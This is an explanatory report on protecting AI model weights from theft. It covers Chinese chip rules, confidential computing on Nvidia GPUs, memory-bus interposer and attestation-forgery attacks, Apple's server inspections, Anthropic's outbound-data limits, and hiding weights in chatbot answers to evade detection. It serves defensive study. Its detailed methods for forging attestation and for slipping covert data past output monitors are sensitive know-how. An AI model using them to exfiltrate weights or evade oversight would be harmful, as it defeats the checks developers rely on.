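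### China's limits on foreign accelerators

During 2025 Chinese officials discouraged the country's technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. On 5 November Reuters reported that officials had since required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the rule could apply very widely.

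The report came from two unnamed sources, who did not identify the agency behind the order and were unsure whether it applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a database entry, lists the ban as in force, but the entry dates from the day of the report, so it doesn't confirm that the ban still applies.

Private companies have faced separate limits, which have changed over time. In early 2026 Washington approved exports of the H200, a more powerful chip from the same generation as the H20, but Beijing restricted purchases. In July Beijing prepared to let selected companies buy limited numbers. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that these companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and quoted a lawyer who thought domestic production could not meet demand in the near term. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China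 in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, though Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping AI chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). As of the end of 2026, the legal supply of new Nvidia accelerators to the mainland has therefore largely ended, regardless of what Chinese regulators would allow.

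These decisions are better explained by industrial policy than by the discovery of a backdoor. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland and told them they could use Hong Kong. A chip that leaked data would leak it from Hong Kong too, but the rule reserves the mainland market for Chinese chip makers, which is the reason the report gave. The H200 approvals do not prove that officials thought the chips were safe, because officials might have accepted a security risk for commercial chatbots that they would not accept for a ministry, but the approvals make it less likely that the CAC had found something alarming in the closely related H20.

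### Whom China would have to trust instead

Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would protect the Chinese government against one threat, because Washington cannot order Huawei to add a kill switch or cut off its customers' updates. The Chinese government can also demand source code and design files from a domestic company much more easily than from an American one.

Switching to Chinese chips would not protect the government against accidental flaws like those British inspectors found in Huawei's network equipment. Huawei's accelerators may be better engineered, but buying from a Chinese company doesn't guarantee that. American intelligence could also recruit an employee of a Chinese chipmaker or tamper with the parts it imports. In June 2026 China was drafting a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres with 80 per cent domestic technology, according to *China drafts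 a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The other 20 per cent could include components that handle unencrypted data or encryption keys.

A private Chinese AI company has different interests from its government. The law that Britain cited against Huawei also lets the Chinese state demand help from domestic chip makers. Using a Chinese chip may better protect a company's weights from the US government, but it creates a risk that the Chinese government will obtain them. Foreign customers who rent computers from a Chinese cloud provider face the same trade-off.

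Switching to domestic chips also has drawbacks. When China imposed the ban on state-funded data centres, US sanctions were limiting how many advanced chips its manufacturers could make, and developers were reluctant to give up Nvidia's software. A shortage of accelerators slows developers' work every day, even if the theft that the ban is meant to prevent never happens.

To guard against theft, a Chinese operator could keep its Nvidia chips behind another supplier's gateway, test every driver update and block all unexplained outbound traffic. These measures would also work against a malicious Huawei chip. They would not help against a chip that stops working unless its maker renews permission for it to run, so the case for domestic chips is stronger for keeping data centres running than for keeping weights secret.

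## Encrypted processing on AI chips, and attacks on the memory bus

Encrypting drives and cables still leaves the weights readable somewhere inside the server. Confidential computing is designed to confine the readable copy to a few chips. Nvidia has built it into its data-centre accelerators since the H100. Researchers have since broken important parts of the protection, mostly through the memory modules beside the server's main processor.

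### The Hermes attack

A server's processor sends a model to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild the whole model. The paper considers companies that sell devices, such as cameras or driving systems, with a private model inside. A customer has physical access to the device and could copy the model to avoid the yearly licence fee.

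The researchers first ran models they already knew and studied how each type of layer appeared in the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Each type uses its own small program on the GPU, so the programs that cross the link reveal the layers. The researchers then put a protocol analyser on the link to record every packet, and had the victim model classify a single image. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the millions of packets were useful. Software put these in order, discarded the rest and reassembled the model.

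Hermes worked on three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs. It took between 5 and 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. The Sorbonne Wi-Fi Trojan attack required the thief to know a model's architecture in advance, but Hermes recovered the architecture as well. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the host and the GPU were each well protected, with an encrypted disk and secure start-up. The attack still worked because the link between the host and the GPU was unencrypted.

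Copying a leading model this way would take more equipment, because an eight-GPU server sends each GPU only part of the model and the thief would need to tap all eight links. A 192-gigabyte share crosses a modern PCIe link in about three seconds, so transfer time would be only a minor obstacle.

### From the key in the chip to the weights in memory

Nvidia's confidential mode requires a similar feature on the main processor, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These features let the processor run a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor withholds the key from the host's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines.

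Nvidia publishes few details of its side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by monitoring an H100's drivers and reading Nvidia's patents. A model reaches the GPU roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then mixes its secret with fingerprints of that firmware to create a second key, which it uses for attestation.
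3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the records with reference values that Nvidia supplies. The main processor signs a similar statement about the virtual machine.
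5. The model's owner keeps the key to the encrypted weights on another machine. If both statements are satisfactory, that machine sends the key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

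The weights are unencrypted inside that region of an H100, and a firewall keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues read about 4 million positions in the GPU's control space. Only 1,042 returned a value, and the researchers urged Nvidia to explain what those positions are for. A thief could also try to open the package and probe the wiring to the memory chips, but this is difficult and would quite likely destroy the GPU. Nvidia's threat model, its list of the attacks it intends to stop, excludes such probing.

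With this mode on, a Hermes-style tap should record only encrypted weights. Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the H100. The headers of many commands crossed the link in readable form, and the timing of some transfers hinted at their size, but neither leak revealed any weights. However, the weights themselves travel through CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. The researchers could only infer how CUDA protects them, so outside evidence is weakest for the transfers that carry the weights.

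*The Serialized Bridge* (2026), summarising earlier measurements, reports that in this mode the H100 runs calculation-heavy work at close to its normal speed but slows down when a job moves a lot of data between the processor and the GPU.

### What Blackwell adds

Large models need several GPUs, but Nvidia's first software for the H100 allowed only one in each confidential virtual machine. Nvidia later added a mode that assigns all of a server's GPUs to one customer. That mode doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, for speed reasons, so a compromised switch on those links could read any data the GPUs exchange.

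Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the GPU also withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds. It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, but no Blackwell chip was available for the paper's tests. Encrypting this memory would make probing the wires even less useful.

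Blackwell's drivers still used staging buffers when Gu and colleagues examined the release notes. A planned replacement, Trusted I/O, will let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, leaving fewer separate paths for programmers to protect. Linux gained its first support for the necessary encryption in February 2026. *The Serialized Bridge* points out that on servers with several Blackwell GPUs, attestation does not yet let a customer verify the software that manages the NVLink switches or the routes it sets up. Encryption should keep a misdirected transfer unreadable, but the customer has to trust the host's account of how it has connected the GPUs.

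### Three cheap attacks in 2025

An accelerator's memory is inside its package, but the main processor's memory modules sit in exposed slots on the motherboard. An attacker can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to record or interfere with all the traffic between them. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used an interposer to observe which memory addresses a protected program accessed. Estimates put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on confidential computing often dismissed such attacks as laboratory exercises.

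The newer attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same encrypted result. An attacker who can sometimes guess what the processor wrote can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later. The processor also cannot check whether the contents of a memory module are current.

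| Attack | Processors and memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD processors with SEV-SNP; DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel; compromised AMD's protected virtual machines |
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

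Battering RAM's interposer redirects one memory address to another, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor treats as harmless. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built it with colleagues in Birmingham. The university noted that Intel and AMD had fixed the researchers' earlier attack in software. Those fixes check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but the new interposer behaves normally until the check is over.

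WireTap's interposer reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics. The team used it to break SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

The same group then moved to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took a key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date and officially trusted. To sign an attestation, Intel's software uses a secret one-time number, which it processes a few bits at a time by looking up entries in a table. The interposer recorded the encrypted entries as the software filled the table, then recognised each one as the software read it back. This revealed the one-time number. The signing key follows from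 it by ordinary algebra:

signing key = (*s* × one-time number − *h*) / *r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modular. The attack needed only one signature.

The dictionary method works better on keys than on weights. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for sixteen 8-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to catalogue. However, a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory.

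An interposer alone doesn't achieve any of this. According to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the host's operating system. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one of the server's memory channels, so they altered the operating system to send the data they wanted through it. Their recording equipment was also bulky, and they had to slow the memory down. A dishonest operator could do this in a rented room, but a foreign intelligence service would find it much harder to do unnoticed in someone else's data centre.

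### A genuine GPU in another building

The memory-bus attacks undermined the guarantees of Nvidia GPUs without extracting any key from one. A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists, but the remote checker relies on the main processor's statement to know that the virtual machine asking for secrets is protected and is the one using that GPU. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge that statement.

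Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. A web interface for a language model then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection.

The danger to a model's owner arises when the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who could reach that server and present a forged statement could obtain the key and decrypt the complete file. The attacker wouldn't need to copy anything out of a GPU or tamper with the owner's servers, because the stolen signing key could come from an Intel machine bought elsewhere.

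The owner can block that version of the attack by keeping a list of the individual processors allowed to receive secrets. Intel (2025) recommends something similar, noting that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. But the list doesn't help if someone has altered a server on it, because the stolen key would belong to an approved machine.

Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine machine and then divert the connection to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private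 AI processing in WhatsApp.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but replied that such physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop. Intel acknowledged that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against an attacker with physical access, and noted that it had published this limit in 2021. It maintained this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the DDR5 attack. AMD announced no fix in either *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the memory-redirection attack.

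The companies are consistent about this limit, which has a technical reason. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers changed the encryption on every write and could detect old data, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Doing the same for a terabyte of server memory would require storing and checking an enormous number of counters. Intel gave up those guarantees to protect more memory, and Chuang and colleagues report that an update cannot restore them because the encryption is built into the circuit. Intel's newer Xeons do offer an integrity mode that helps against redirected addresses.

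Many customers have nonetheless bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the machine's operator. A 2025 press report, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, described "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that sell and use it. A maker can also go further than its threat model requires. In December 2025, AMD released patches for another physical attack, on its security processor, although it maintained that the attack was out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

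The makers leave physical security to whoever runs the building. This is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose guards, locked racks and cameras can keep an intruder from fitting an interposer, but it doesn't fully cover equipment altered before delivery. If an interposer is already in the server when it arrives, somebody has to open the case to find it. That inspection is feasible because an interposer is visible, and checking memory slots is far easier than photographing a chip's transistors. An attacker at a memory factory could try to build the same function into the module, where nobody would see it. There is no public case of this, though the attack that preceded Battering RAM worked by reprogramming a small chip on an ordinary module.

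A remote customer also needs to find out where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation doesn't address a machine's physical location. Timing checks like those proposed for tracking exported chips would be too coarse, because they would only place the machine within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which could contain both a guarded data centre and a nearby garage. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines in its own secure premises. This would help against an operator who lies about the location, but the customer would again be trusting an organisation instead of a chip.

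### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that removes some of the practical obstacles. It works at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data and accepts it as current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The interposer also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker still needs control of the server. Even so, the interposer is a much more plausible implant than the bench of laboratory equipment used in TEE.fail.

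Several attacks on AMD processors needed no hardware, and the makers cannot dismiss those as out of scope. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes how altered start-up firmware could leave the processor's internal routing open to changes after the protection was supposedly active. The host could then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. AMD's own threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, so the company failed to deliver protection it had promised. In September, a related attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026) diverted the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled. The start-up checks passed even though the memory protections were never in place.

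These two attacks matter for the theft scenario that began with a hijacked management controller (BMC). An intruder who could use the BMC to replace the start-up firmware would have been in a good position to try Fabricked and so defeat the mechanism that should have contained the intrusion.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, introduced in 2021, derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can produce a key for whatever firmware version the customer demands, so a processor can appear fully patched when it isn't. Installing an update doesn't make a leaked secret confidential again, so the owner has to stop trusting that processor.

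### Which compromised parts it contains

Confidential computing greatly reduces the number of components an attacker could use to steal a model, but not to zero. The table assumes a Blackwell server with every protection switched on and no unpatched flaws.

| Compromised part | Can it read the weights? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system or hypervisor | No | It sees only encrypted memory and traffic |
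| BMC | No | Attestation should reveal changes to the GPU's firmware |
| Drive, network card, DPU, router or optical module | No, if the virtual machine encrypts what it sends | The keys stay inside the virtual machine |
| PCIe or NVLink connection | No | The sender encrypts the data first |
| Memory module or slot | Possibly | An interposer can help an attacker steal keys or forge attestations |
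| Main processor | Yes | It decrypts the virtual machine's memory |
| Accelerator | Yes | It calculates with readable weights |
| Software inside the virtual machine | Yes | Attestation identifies it but doesn't find its mistakes |

The protection shown in the upper half of the table is valuable because it covers the equipment behind most of the publicly documented flaws and disputes, including server management chips (BMCs), drive firmware, Huawei's routers and Chinese optical modules. Gu and colleagues explicitly list the BMC among the tools an attacker may use. If an attacker installs different firmware on the GPU, that firmware should fail the comparison with Nvidia's reference values. Any of these parts could still stop the server from working, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

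A malicious accelerator would pass attestation, because the attestation report describes the firmware and settings, and a chip with a hardware Trojan can report both accurately. Designs that build on confidential computing usually assume the chip is trustworthy. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about a model and its training, states this assumption explicitly for Intel's processor and the H100.

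Such a chip would still need a way to send the weights out, and encryption cuts it off from most of the server. But it could use the unencrypted headers and timing signals that Gu and colleagues found as a covert channel to an accomplice who controls the host. The accomplice can already record the encrypted weights as they pass through the staging buffer, so the chip would have to leak only the session key, which is perhaps 32 bytes long. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack, and it would require a compromised chip and a compromised host to work together. Still, the possibility suggests that encrypting the remaining headers would improve security more than their contents imply.

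The model's owner also has to trust whoever controls the accelerator's firmware. A thief who stole only Nvidia's firmware-signing key could run hostile firmware, but its fingerprint would not match the reference values used to check it. Someone who also controlled those values could make the hostile firmware pass the check. Nvidia controls both the key and the values, so its confidential mode cannot protect a Chinese company from Nvidia or the US government, even if it protects the company from its cloud provider.

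Some leakage also bypasses the encrypted links. *Kraken* (2026) measured radio emissions from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, while it ran a language model, and detected signals related to the calculation beyond the chip's immediate vicinity. The researchers called this a proof of concept. Recovering a trillion weights in a crowded data center would be much harder, but a company's small set of changes to an open model would be an easier target.

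A developer that already owns accelerators with this feature has a strong reason to use it. The drawbacks are mainly slower transfers and more complicated software, and a thief then has to compromise the processor, the accelerator or the memory beside them instead of any one of dozens of cheaper parts. Besides requiring a successful attestation, the developer should still release the weights only to machines that are on an approved list and were physically checked on arrival.

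## Inspected servers and limits on outbound data at Apple and Anthropic

Confidential computing doesn't stop a thief who has altered the accelerator, and it can fail if someone has fitted an interposer beside the main processor. Apple and Anthropic have each published a defence against part of this threat. Apple inspects the servers of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, before they handle anyone's data. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that an intruder already inside needs a long time to steal a model.

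Apple and Anthropic are protecting very different amounts of data. A user's request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) may be only a few hundred bytes, which a thief could hide in almost any traffic, so Apple has to keep hostile equipment out. A leading model's weights take up about a terabyte, so limiting the rate of outbound data is a serious obstacle to stealing them.

### How Apple checks a server

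*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of its system of that name, describes server checks that start at the factory. Staff there inventory each server's components and photograph them in high resolution, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys. These keys depend on an identifier inside the Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple's chips, and Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests. Users' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

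According to Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), members of three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing the certificates, at a ceremony that may cover thousands of servers. Software runs five checks on each server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. The equipment that signs the certificates stays offline, and the teams confirm that it has signed nothing since the last ceremony. Apple also has to track who has custody of each server throughout its life.

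The auditors concluded that these controls were effective in the year to April 2026. Apple publishes a new audit every quarter, which is far more outside scrutiny than most server buyers arrange. But the audit tests whether Apple followed its procedure, and it can't prove that no server contains an implant. It also doesn't cover the guards and locks at three outside companies that house some of the servers. The auditors list flaws in a manufacturer's design and persistent, well-equipped attackers among the things such controls may fail to stop.

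Comparing images of a server's components taken at the factory with images taken on arrival is a good defence against interdiction. The NSA could copy a factory seal, but an extra part inside the case would not match the factory images. The method is weaker against someone who tampers with the server before the first images are taken, because the alteration would appear in both sets. The images are also unlikely to reveal a hardware Trojan inside a chip, so Apple would still have to destroy sample chips to look for one.

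### From users' data to weights

Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might still get a few altered servers past the inspection, so it makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to one of them. Requests carry no identity and pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. The user's device also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. One compromised server would therefore receive a small, roughly random share of requests, and an attacker who wanted a particular person's requests would have to compromise much of the fleet.

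This doesn't protect weights, because every server that runs a model needs the same weights and a thief can steal them by compromising any one of those servers. PCC also deletes a user's data once it has answered the request, but the weights have to stay for as long as the server runs the model.

The inspections would carry over much better to protecting model weights. A developer could keep its weights encrypted and send the key only to servers that had passed checks like Apple's. PCC servers also have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the usual tool for logging in to a server and giving it commands. Only a fixed set of measurements and log entries can leave the server. These restrictions would also limit a weight thief's options, but they would leave engineers with fewer tools for repairing a server, which may be a real problem in a cluster where thousands of accelerators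 have to work together.

Apple could design PCC this way because it makes the chips, the servers and the operating system. In June 2026 it extended the service to hardware it doesn't make. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Titan, Google's own security chip. Google Cloud says it isolates virtual machines with Intel's and Nvidia's confidential computing features.

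Apple keeps a ledger of all Google hardware in the PCC fleet. It can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. If a component could leak users' data, roots of trust from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Both measures would have made the TEE.fail attack harder, because a signing key taken from a second-hand Intel server should not match the ledger, and the attacker would also have to defeat another company's chip.

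*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the arrangement also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Like other attestation, the second root of trust would not expose a Trojan in an accelerator's circuit. Apple's announcement doesn't mention imaging the components of Google's servers. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

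### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for the precautions it takes when a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones. Some of these precautions guard against theft of the model's weights.

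Anthropic restricts the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are. If outbound traffic is unusually heavy, its security systems can block it. Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become strict enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised its systems in most other ways. It also regarded the limits as preparation for moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, which it might eventually have to do. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and this knowledge helped it detect intrusions.

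The limits on outbound data are one of more than 100 controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. An employee who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Changes to important code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders. At the time of the report, 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks.

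Most of these measures would do little against compromised hardware. The two-person rule controls what employees can request, but a server that answers users' questions already has the weights in memory, and malicious firmware on it can read them without anyone's approval. A list of approved programs for laptops doesn't cover the management controller (BMC) of a rented server. The outbound limit is the main exception, because it applies however the thief got in.

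Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process weights, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It explicitly excludes employees who have such access or can request it, states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic therefore does not promise that ASL-3 will stop the attackers most likely to alter a server in transit or put a Trojan in a chip. The limit on outbound data might still slow them down, but Anthropic did not claim that it would defeat them.

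### How much time a limit buys

Sending out a terabyte of weights (a trillion weights at 8 bits each) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so a theft may well be finished before anyone has investigated the first alarm. If outbound data is limited to 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 93 days.

Those 93 days are only useful if somebody notices the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief every day. If the theft takes *T* days, then

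probability that the theft succeeds = (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 1 per cent per day, a thief who needs 93 days has a 39 per cent chance of success. At the 0.1 per cent that the researchers use in their estimates, the thief's chance rises to 91 per cent. A strict limit therefore gains a developer very little if its monitoring is poor.

The thief can also make the file smaller. Companies that compress a model normally want it to keep running quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its makers had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

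A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Its score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.5 bits per weight, and reached only 65.5 even at 3 bits. The researchers gave it much less repair training, which may explain part of the loss. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how far its numbers had moved, not whether it still answered questions well. These results don't show that a leading model would survive such compression. However, a thief with enough computing power for repairs could probably accept more damage than a company selling a compressed model, and a developer would be unwise to base its limit on outbound data on the size of the original file.

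The other way for a thief to save time is to take different parts of the model from different sites. The table shows the effect of doing this when a developer runs the same model at ten sites, each with its own limit on outbound data, and the thief has access to all of them. The compressed file is the trillion-weight model at 1.15 bits per weight, or 144 gigabytes.

| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second per site | At 1 megabit per second per site |
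|---|---|---|
| Whole file from one site | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Compressed file from one site | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Whole file from ten sites | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| Compressed file from ten sites | 2 minutes | 1.3 days |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example: 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At a megabit per second each, they would finish in 13 minutes. An attacker is unlikely to compromise so many servers separately, but the servers may share a firmware flaw that could expose them all. The limit on outbound data therefore has to apply to the total from every copy of the model, including those in other companies' data centres. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security, and its examples include code review and audit logs, but not outbound limits.

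Compression takes computing power on the victim's own machines, which a watchful operator might notice. Brown and colleagues also tried three defences in the model itself. The first, training the weights to resist compression, made them only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second, regularly changing the weights without affecting the model's answers, is meant to stop a thief from combining pieces taken at different times. The researchers found a way to reuse one layer after such a change with little computation, though recovering the whole model looked much harder. The third was a hidden mark in the weights that records the time and the source server. It survived further training, but the researchers didn't test it against deliberate removal. Such a mark could be especially useful after a hardware theft, because it might identify a compromised machine that had passed every other check.

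### Weights hidden in answers

A storage system for weights may need almost no outside connection, but a chatbot has to send answers to its users. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to 3 terabytes a day, or an average of 278 megabits per second. Any limit on the service's total outbound data has to be higher than that average, and a thief who could use all of the bandwidth would have a terabyte within eight hours.

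If software at the gateway checks that everything leaving looks like a normal answer, the thief has to hide the weights inside genuine answers. A compromised server can encode the weights in its choices between words that would fit equally well, while the thief collects the answers through fake accounts. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has at most 200,000 such accounts and that a tenth of each answer's data can carry hidden bits. The table applies their assumptions to the same terabyte of weights.

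| What an average user receives each day | Whole file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| Text and one image | 33 days | 4.7 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 1 hour | 9 minutes |

Images, speech and video change the result completely. A developer can reduce the danger by producing them on machines that don't hold the language model's weights, and by strictly limiting what passes between those machines and the ones that do.

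A company can also reduce the amount of data its models send out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. At that ratio, 3 terabytes of daily answers would become 90 gigabytes, and a thief who took over the entire flow would still need 11 days to copy the weights. In a more radical version, a small model outside the protected area drafts the answer, and the large model answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. For a billion answers, the large model would send out 1.25 gigabytes. But on the harder tests, this closed only 7 to 38 per cent of the gap between the small model and the large one, so customers would often get noticeably worse answers.

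A third possibility is to check whether a server is hiding data in its choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with its own copy of the weights can repeat the calculation with the same seed and compare the results. Checking a finished answer this way is several times faster than generating one. In 2025 experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, the check limited the hidden data that could leak through one 30-billion-weight model's answers to under 0.5 per cent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights from a server that sends a terabyte of answers a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

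Even uncompromised servers don't always produce matching outputs, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens when there was no attack. They turned the 2025 method into a simple alarm, which went off for nearly every uncompromised server and missed their basic attack. This was partly because of the alarm rule they chose, since the earlier paper had not specified one. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the basic attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

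A thief who also knows the seed can do better by hiding bits only where two tokens are nearly tied and an honest server might have picked either. On one model, such a thief leaked 0.03 bits per token through 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than a year, even if all the answers to 100 million users carried hidden bits. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or a dozen or so long answers.

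Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three of these papers on answers. This suggests the company takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that Anthropic checks its own answers this way. The checking server would need a full copy of the weights, so it would have to be at least as trustworthy as the servers it checks. Its advantage is that it has to send out only verdicts, which need hardly any bandwidth.

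### Hardware that avoids the gateway

A limit at the main gateway doesn't count data that leaves through a BMC's own port or, as in the Sorbonne experiment, a chip's own radio. The management network needs a separate limit, which could be far stricter than the one for customers' answers because normal traffic there is light. The limit wouldn't affect firmware updates, which travel inwards. For rented servers, the cloud company generally runs this network, so the developer has to rely on that company to set and enforce the limit.

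Operators can't limit the data a hidden radio sends, but they can inspect servers for parts that shouldn't be there, as Apple does, or shield the room and listen for unexpected signals. The gateway is also hardware that somebody could compromise. Using two gateways in a row from different makers would make this harder, but it would require more equipment and add more ways for the connection to fail.

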